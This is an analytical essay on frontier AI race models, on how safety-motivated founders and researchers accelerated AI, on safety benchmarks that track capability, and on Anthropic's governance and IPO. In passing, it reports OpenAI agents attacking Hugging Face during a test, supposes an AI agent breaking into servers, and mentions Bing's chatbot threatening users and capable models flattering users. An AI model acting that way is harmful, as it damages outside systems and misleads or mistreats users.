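| 20% | 17.0% | Rivals don't change, and entry helps |
| 22% | 18.4% | Rivals become more reckless, but entry still helps |
| 25% | 20.5% | Entry hurts |

Entry can therefore help even without a race to the top, as long as rivals don't become much riskier. How much riskier they can become before entry stops helping depends on how often the entrant wins and how much safer it really is. If the entrant won only 10% of the time, r could rise to at most 21.1%. If it still won 30% of the time but its own risk was 18% instead of 10%, the limit would be 20.9%.

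The example also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If any developer can cause one, whether or not it wins, a careful entrant adds a danger of its own. Suppose the entrant's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the rivals' systems. The rivals' combined risk would then have to fall from 20% to about 11% to keep the total at 20%. In that case, only a real race to the top could justify entry. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any developer had won the race, so developers can do some kinds of harm without winning.

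### How rivals respond

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which the least careful player determines the danger for everyone. A stricter player, such as a careful new entrant, would give up some chance of winning without reducing the danger, so it would have a reason to loosen its rules. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone, all players are equally reckless, and the player who most wants to win determines how reckless they are.

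Yet Polborn also found that, if players value winning much less than they fear disaster, a race between two competitors is the most dangerous and adding more makes it safer. With more players, a small cut in precautions is less likely to decide who wins. But a reckless player endangers itself even when it loses, so the risk it takes by cutting precautions doesn't shrink as players are added, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*.

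A year later, Polborn co-developed a model with the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They found that splitting the same total among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. But according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three work, they also found that rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution. A public project that put safety before speed could have the same effect.

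This is some of the best theoretical support for a careful entrant, but it depends on rivals believing the commitment. A company that says it must stay at the frontier will struggle to convince them, because it has also told them it will keep up if they speed up.

Belief alone may not be enough either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled a period in which AI goes from automating AI programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three companies racing at full speed would have a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages.

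| Who is racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two companies | 53% |
| Three companies | 75% |
| Three, one of which puts only 10% of its computing power into making AI more capable | 68% |
| Three, one of which almost stops making AI more capable | 57% |
| Three, all bound by a rule to almost stop | 6% |

In the full race, each company puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable. When one almost stops, the other two cut their share only to 35%. That achieves 27% of what the common rule would. The table also implies that a third company could enter, almost stop, and still leave the danger slightly higher than if it had stayed out. If anything, this comparison understates the danger of entering, because Gan assumes that an extra company at the same pace adds no danger.

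One company's restraint can make its rivals speed up. If N companies are racing on equal terms and one becomes slightly more careful, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than N × (N − 2) times what each surviving company keeps anyway. That threshold is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four, so restraint is more likely to backfire when there are more companies.

Profit-seeking companies might also restrain themselves without a careful entrant. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Any company ahead of that knowledge exposes both to the risk of a disaster. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, the leader eventually pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At levels of danger in between, either pattern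 can last.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can build a hidden lead before its rival can respond. This suggests the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about the effect of teams knowing more about each other, partly because the teams in their model choose precautions only once and can't react to each other later. Embedded evaluators who report on companies' internal models look more useful if companies can keep adjusting to what their rivals do.

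### The saviour's trap

A careful company may also be more tempted to rush than a careless one. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a developer that thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Besides the usual profit from being first, it sees a further benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (its own chance of safe AI − its rival's chance)

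Suppose a developer thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%, and that a catastrophe would cost 100 times what the winner stands to earn. By its estimate, winning instead of its rival would reduce the expected cost of a catastrophe by ten times those earnings. This premium on winning grows with the cost of a catastrophe, so the developer has more reason to hurry the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be.

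If the developer is right, deploying first may be the safer choice. But the calculation uses the developer's own estimate. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and both will then rush, though at least one must be wrong. Tan's model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that developers can only lead or follow, so they cannot negotiate a slower pace.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants' choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. A careful company in the lead might therefore set a good example for its rivals while also making them more inclined to take risks because they are behind. This is limited evidence,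 since people playing a game may not behave like companies with boards and investors.

### When safety research leads to more risk

Even if rivals copy a careful company's safety methods, they may give up some of the added safety to go faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this "risk compensation" using a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. A better method makes any given AI system safer, but it also makes a more powerful system look acceptable. Competition encourages developers to build that system, which can cancel out the whole safety gain.

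The effect of a new safety method depends on how careful the developer already was. A developer that ignores safety may already be building the most powerful system it can, so the method can only make that system safer. A somewhat careful developer has been limiting its system's power for safety's sake and can use the method to build a more powerful one. Small improvements may therefore do the most good at the least careful companies. Safety research can raise the total risk only if the method works equally well on systems of every power level and the winner is decided by a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

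Gan's figures suggest that companies would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of more productive safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

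Risk compensation also matters to anyone deciding which company to support. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, warns that subsidising safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make a race safer unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

### Which of these quantities can anyone measure?

The entrant's chance of winning is the easiest to estimate. Benchmarks and release dates show roughly how far apart the companies are, though they may have stronger unreleased systems. The rewards for coming first are also partly visible. If the second and third companies keep plenty of customers and investors, a small lead isn't decisive, and most of these models predict less reckless behaviour.

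Nobody can measure the chance that a particular company will cause a catastrophe. Outside evaluators can compare safeguards, testing time and past incidents, which may show that one company is more careful than another. But they can't tell whether the two companies' risks are 10% and 20% or 10% and 11%. In the invented example, the size of that gap determines how much recklessness a careful competitor's entry can cause before the entry makes the race more dangerous.

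Risk compensation could be measured if companies disclosed more. An evaluator could record how long a company tests its models and how it divides its computing power, then check whether either changes after the company adopts a better safety method.

The effect of a careful company's entry on its rivals is the hardest to establish, because that requires knowing what the rivals would have done without it. Launch dates, internal messages and changes in testing schedules can provide clues.

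### What the models leave out

Most of these models count only catastrophes as harms, so an entrant whose hiring software discriminates or whose data centre pollutes a town looks as good as one that does neither. The models also mostly leave out benefits to customers, such as lower prices or better medical tools. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, include these benefits and let companies withdraw an unsafe product. They found that competition can make companies release too early, but also that a company may wait too long because it wants a rival to test the market first.

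Regulation is usually missing as well, or appears only as a rule that everyone obeys. A real law might bind American companies but not Chinese ones, or exempt small developers. A careful company could help pass a law that slows its rivals, which would lower r in the invented example even if none of them chose to copy it. It could also make the race less safe if its success persuaded legislators that voluntary promises were enough.

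These models also don't deal separately with misuse by customers. They mostly treat a disaster as the result of a failure in a developer's own precautions. But a person planning a biological attack can try every available AI model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. A careful entrant whose model refuses to help doesn't stop that person from using a rival's. If the entrant's own safeguards have a gap, it has given the attacker one more model to use.

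## Did safety-motivated people speed up AI?

The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic offers some evidence of whether real developers hurried because of people who feared AI, which can't be determined from race models. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find money when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

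Altman was needling a critic, but he also meant the remark partly as praise, because he thought it safer to reach AGI soon and by gradual steps. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. If Altman is even partly right, warnings about superintelligence helped create the companies that are now trying to build it. Some of the people who gave such warnings also built more capable models, and one of their safety methods made chatbots easier to sell.

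### Founders and funders

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg looked for money at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman machines. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, reports that Yudkowsky introduced them there to the investor Peter Thiel, who backed them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, invested later.

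Thiel liked DeepMind partly because backing it was a contrarian bet. According to another review of Mallaby's book, he had stopped investing by late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Yudkowsky's introduction therefore mattered most in those first two years. In the autumn of 2012, Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet. Google soon bought their tiny company for $44 million, after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid. DeepMind might never have started without Thiel, but large companies would have invested heavily in neural networks anyway.

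The case for OpenAI's importance is stronger. In May 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Kokotajlo later said that Musk, Altman and Sutskever had feared Hassabis would become a "dictator using AGI", according to Windows Central. Kokotajlo wasn't at OpenAI then, but emails from the time support this account. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI has published, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success increased every year. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk of his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it.

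It is uncertain whether somebody else would have started a laboratory similar to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Altman recalled that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. Few organisations then named AGI as their goal, although founders tend to exaggerate how isolated they were in the early days. Fear of AI also brought OpenAI funding, including $30 million in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk.

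Anthropic came out of a dispute inside OpenAI. According to the New Yorker (April 2026), Brockman responded to Hedley's plan for cooperation between laboratories by asking how to win. Alexander says that this and similar arguments left Amodei leading a safety faction against Brockman's business faction, and that Brockman usually got his way. Amodei was then vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. Both left in 2020 and later criticised Altman, according to Fortune (2025).

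In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao adds that the group believed Altman had let them think they had a say in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided. Hao thinks they also wanted power for themselves. They were in a hurry because the cost of training a competitive model kept rising. "We're on a clock," one of them told her. So people who thought OpenAI was moving too carelessly had a reason to start a competitor quickly.

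Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has told critics that the founders could easily have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He is defending his own decision, but other people who left OpenAI have raised large sums without trouble. Tallinn's refusal to invest would probably have changed little, and the founders' decision to build frontier models mattered much more.

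In all three cases, people who feared what AI might do or who might control it responded by building it. DeepMind's founders did so early. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Starting these companies spread control over AI more widely, but it also gave each company more rivals, which is a source of danger in several of the race models.

### Safety researchers who built larger models

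In 2025 a critic inside the AI safety community published a long essay accusing Anthropic's leading researchers of being "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. The critic admits that the essay isn't balanced, and it relies heavily on Hao's book. The first of its five charges is about the work those researchers did at OpenAI, and the other four concern Anthropic's own conduct, including its lobbying and military ties.

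GPT-2 grew out of safety research. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams was teaching a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which attempts looked better. Amodei wanted to try the same method on a system that could hold a real conversation about human values, but no such system existed. His colleague Alec Radford, who was not known as a safety researcher, had built a small language model called GPT-1. Together they built a bigger one, GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but waited about nine months to release it in full because it feared misuse.

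Amodei then argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible without immediately releasing them. According to Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to get ahead of less careful developers and use the lead to work on safety. Some colleagues preferred to enlarge the models in smaller steps, but Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. At the time, doctoral students at top universities considered ten chips a luxury. OpenAI published the resulting model, GPT-3, in 2020.

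In January of that year Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, who all went on to help found Anthropic, had published a paper on "scaling laws" with six colleagues. It gave formulas for how much a language model improves as it gets bigger. One of them was:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, excluding those that only encode vocabulary. The formula assumes enough data and training. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a drop of about 5%, and making the model ten times larger cuts the loss by 16%. These gains are modest, but they were so regular that a company, or any competitor that read the paper, could estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

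Rivals did notice. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo in favour of scaling up language models. Hao says that DeepMind then put more resources into them because of GPT-3. At Google, Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders held back. Meta's leaders also turned down their own researchers.

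Meanwhile "Stochastic Parrots", by Gebru and her co-authors, asked how big a language model was too big. On this point the record favours the ethics community, whose best-known members questioned scaling while some of the best-known safety researchers were building larger models. Most safety researchers, however, had no part in GPT-3.

### Their reasons, and the replies

The researchers at OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead, including that they expected to use their lead to make the models safe before selling them. That plan failed when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the paper about it. Amodei had not wanted to release it so early and apparently felt that Altman had misled him.

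They also worried about a "hardware overhang". If developers trained only small models while chips improved, someone could later build a much larger one in a single step, leaving society less time to react. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, has said this effect seems real in hindsight. He guessed that avoiding the overhang did more good than all the extra safety work that slower progress five years earlier would have allowed. The 2025 essay objects that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more of them. That objection became much stronger after ChatGPT, when demand for AI chips far exceeded supply.

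In the comments below the essay, an Anthropic employee said that many of its factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee didn't address the claims individually, and cited information that isn't public. Another commenter objected more generally that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, the people who do that work will on average care less about the danger. The commenter thought this loss would be much larger than any gain from slower progress.

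Researchers who worry about safety cannot always steer the companies they work for. Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI but still lost the argument over releasing GPT-3. He gained real control only by starting his own company, Anthropic, which added a competitor.

### Would others have done it anyway?

OpenAI would probably have built much larger models even without Amodei, though the next increase in size might have been smaller. Radford had started the GPT series, and Sutskever was officially in charge of scaling it up, as the essay acknowledges. In July 2017, before GPT-1 existed, Sutskever told his colleagues that each year "we'll need to exponentially increase our hardware spend", according to emails OpenAI published.

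Other companies were building larger models too.

| Announced | Developer | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion |

In the year before February 2020, the largest language models grew about elevenfold in size. At that pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's size around January 2021, so OpenAI got there roughly eight months sooner. This rough estimate probably understates OpenAI's influence, because Nvidia and Microsoft were partly building on GPT-2, and because each step cost more than the last and a more cautious company might have stopped. The second review of Mallaby's book says that even DeepMind underestimated scaling in about 2019 and fell behind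 for a while. But researchers at Baidu had already published similar scaling laws in 2017, so the idea didn't depend on OpenAI.

The essay's guess is that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hao's reporting gives this some support. She found that investors and large companies in China and Silicon Valley spent heavily on language models only after ChatGPT showed that people wanted them.

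By the autumn of 2022, though, several others were close. Google had an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA. Character.AI opened its service to the public that September. In October, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as good as GPT-3 that people could run at home, "before Stability or someone else does". He added that this would make it harder for new competitors to get funding. The email came out in the 2026 trial between Musk and Altman, and Simon Willison posted it on his blog. These efforts show that a chatbot boom was coming soon in 2022, but because they all followed GPT-3, it might not have come as soon if OpenAI had never existed.

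Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If it had released Claude then, the AI boom might have begun half a year earlier. But Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot circulated inside OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT that November, and added to the pressure to launch. If so, Anthropic helped speed up ChatGPT's release even though it had held back its own chatbot.

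### Human feedback and ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017. Christiano saw it as a basic solution that researchers had to get working before they could study its failures and develop something better. The method also made language models far more pleasant to use. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

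In January 2023 Christiano published an assessment of whether he had done more harm than good. He thought training a model to imitate good answers written by people worked nearly as well as using human feedback, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to their business. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on feedback and early language models put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top ten. He estimated that he had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

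Christiano added that footnote partly in response to Oliver Habryka, another member of the safety community, who had objected in the comments on the original post. Habryka argued that human feedback was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano calculated that this would speed up progress by a week or two, and put the effect of the whole release at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI.

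Both estimates now look low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next. $10 billion seems too small a share of that growth to attribute to ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT didn't cause all of it and another chatbot might have started the same boom a few months later.

It is harder to say how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in February 2023, and Habryka took this as a sign of what happens when a company skips human feedback. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence of how much human feedback matters.

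Christiano himself thought the safety community's part in training large language models was a stronger argument against it than its work on human feedback. This seems right, because a method for improving a chatbot's behavior is of little use until someone has built a capable chatbot.

Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, rejects the defence that others would soon have done the same. It argues that pushing capabilities forward does more harm than it seems to, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify doing so. Another problem with the defence is that if ten laboratories each expect the other nine to go ahead, each can call its own contribution negligible, even though together they cause all of the acceleration.

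### When a safety score measures ability

The overlap between making AI safer and making it more useful goes well beyond one method. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether researchers' safety tests measure something other than safety. Many of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so the criticism came from inside the safety community.

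They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in their results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable model always scored as safer, and −100% that it always scored as less safe.

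| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would like | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
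| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first four safety tests in the table measure ability as well as the ability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined had this problem. A company could train a larger model, report better results on these tests and call it progress on safety. Researchers applying for grants have a similar temptation.

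The lower half of the table shows that more capable models flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Scores on most of the bias tests were only weakly related to capability. A developer therefore can't expect discrimination, jailbreaks or dangerous knowledge to go away as models improve, which gives both research communities a reason to work on these problems.

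The study found that many safety scores can't distinguish a safer model from a more capable one. Those scores therefore can't show what safety research achieved, and the study doesn't show that the research sped AI up. The figure of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety test. For example, the study included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, because its makers hoped it would help people learn to supervise systems that know more than they do. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison, and the 26 models are now very old. Developers have since trained models specifically against sycophancy and jailbreaks, so the correlations for those two may have changed the most.

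### An earlier date or a different leader

Making AI arrive some months earlier is a different effect from changing which companies lead, and the two can have opposite consequences for the public.

Speeding up AI brings both its benefits and its harms sooner. If Amodei is right that researchers could have learned little about alignment from the models of 2023, losing eight months in 2020 set alignment research back very little. The loss may have affected governments more, because they need time to hold hearings, write laws and hire people to enforce them. They could have done some of that without a powerful model to study.

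A change in which companies lead AI development can last much longer than a speed-up. Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the strongest developers today might be Google's older AI division, Meta and Baidu. Some members of the safety community think the present leaders are clearly better than companies that never thought about extinction. Anthropic's early safety framework and its embedded evaluators lend some support to this view.

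Developers that worry about extinction aren't always slower to release their models. Google had LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public out of ordinary corporate caution, partly over its reputation. It hurried only after OpenAI, a company founded to make AI safe, released ChatGPT. Meta better supports the view that worried developers are slower, since its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the danger while the company released its models' weights.

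### What else the warnings produced

The same warnings led people to work on reducing the danger. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit for alignment research, whose evaluation team became METR. In 2024 he took charge of AI safety at a new US government institute. Britain had announced the first such institute in November 2023, and its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI.

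Some regulation would have come without any talk of extinction. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, mainly to address present harms and risks to people's rights. The warnings probably mattered much more for the institutes and the frontier laws, which deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

These gains are hard to weigh against the acceleration, because nobody knows how many months of faster progress a good testing institute is worth. An institute would be worth more if it could stop a release, which the British one cannot do. The gains also came late. Warnings about superintelligence helped DeepMind find its first investor in 2010, but no government had an institute to test advanced AI systems until 2023, and no American state had a law on frontier AI until 2025.

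## Who pays each side, and what that rewards

An executive who sincerely wants to delay a dangerous model may still find it hard, because employees, investors and suppliers all depend on the launch. A researcher may hesitate to criticise a company whose shares pay for their grant. One can compare these pressures by asking four questions about every group: who pays, what earns people more money or standing, who can dismiss whom, and what happens to someone who reports bad news.

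### Who controls Anthropic

The directors of an ordinary American company work for its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, it says its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

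This duty legally protects directors who put safety before profit, but it does little to force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and at a company of Anthropic's size they need $2 million of listed stock to do so. If an Anthropic agent breaks into someone's servers, the victim can sue for the damage but not for the directors' neglect of the company's mission.

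Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents as the company's main innovation. The trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested". According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

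Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees. The four in office in late 2026 are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees like these may be well able to resist a chief executive, but they would probably need someone else to tell them that a model was dangerous.

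The other three directors depend on the votes of the seven co-founders, who jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the general vote. Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9%. The filing warns them that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The special share lapses if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, outside investors can't vote the founders out for being too cautious or too reckless.

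Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of them have a fortune in Anthropic shares. But they also understand the technology best, and hundreds of them signed the July statement on slowing down, so nobody can be sure how they would vote in a crisis.

A vacancy can weaken the trust too. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was still empty in early October, months after the previous director resigned. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties.

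### The forum critique

Some members of the AI safety community had doubted the trust for years. One argued in 2024 that shareholders could apparently override or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. A longer critique on the Effective Altruism Forum later called the company's governance weak and opaque. Its author suspected that an unpublished agreement with investors might stop the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive, and complained that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder the trust had put on the board, had no visible record of concern about human extinction. People familiar with the leadership's thinking had reportedly said that the company's written safety commitments had little to do with how it made decisions.

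An Anthropic employee, replying to similar criticism elsewhere, said that the trust had formal control and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right director. The company answered the complaint about secrecy in October 2026 by publishing the trust agreement with its filing. But if Mowshowitz has read the documents correctly, the critics were right that other people can override the trust.

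Outside shareholders will also struggle to enforce the agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, that stake is worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' group have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

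The trust rarely decides whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger other developers already create. A second opinion is sensible here, because any company in a race can use that argument. Sharma asks who makes sure that managers seek this approval before they go ahead.

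### The share offering and the cost of a delay

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Without the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, mostly to companies that supply its chips and computing. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

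Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Zinner's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 30, or about $17 billion every 90 days. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Losing all sales for 90 days would therefore be very expensive, but customers would keep paying for existing models during a delay. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic already had $131 billion in cash before the offering. That is enough to pay the whole year's commitments, so Anthropic would find it hard to claim that it couldn't afford a pause of a few months.

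A long pause would be harder, because commitments for later years bring the total to roughly $900 billion. Investors may also have influence without votes. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic in non-voting shares. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. In a 2025 message to staff about raising money from Gulf states, Amodei admitted that the prospect of investment could give investors "some soft power". He thought the company should refuse any conditions.

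Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a delay that cut the price by 10% would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce the loss on what they keep to about $400 million. The pledge gives them less personal financial reason to avoid a delay, but a founder who wants to fund good causes may mind losing the other $1.6 billion as much as if it were their own.

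### What Anthropic told investors

In its filing, Anthropic mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warns that safety assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model. Such warnings make it harder for a shareholder who loses money when Anthropic holds back a model to claim that the company concealed the possibility.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his reading, the company told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. It also said that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, the process that made Amodei call for slower development. These statements can both be true, and together they mean that Anthropic wants a law to restrain a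 process it considers essential to its business as long as no such law exists.

The filing contains 69,800 words on risks to investors and little on risks to everyone else, as Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He wants companies to write a second prospectus for the public. American securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the imbalance isn't evidence of concealment. But it means the document with the strictest penalties for misleading readers isn't written for most of the people AI might harm. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual assessment of its progress towards its charter, is closer to what Chakravorti wants. It includes a commentary from the trust, but the company sets the criteria for success and judges its own performance against them.

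### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had a mission to uphold, fired the chief executive, Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and the board took him back within days. Many of those employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the firing put that deal at risk. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that power had little effect without a staff willing to work for his successor. Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty.

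In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a foundation committee can halt a release. On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, because state officials helped to set the terms and can enforce them. But almost every director initially sat on both boards, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. The foundation's wealth also depends on the company's value.

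In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, when it was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A confidential filing lets regulators comment on a draft before anyone else sees it. Altman postponed the sale in September, so OpenAI is still private and outsiders can't compare its warnings to investors with Anthropic's.

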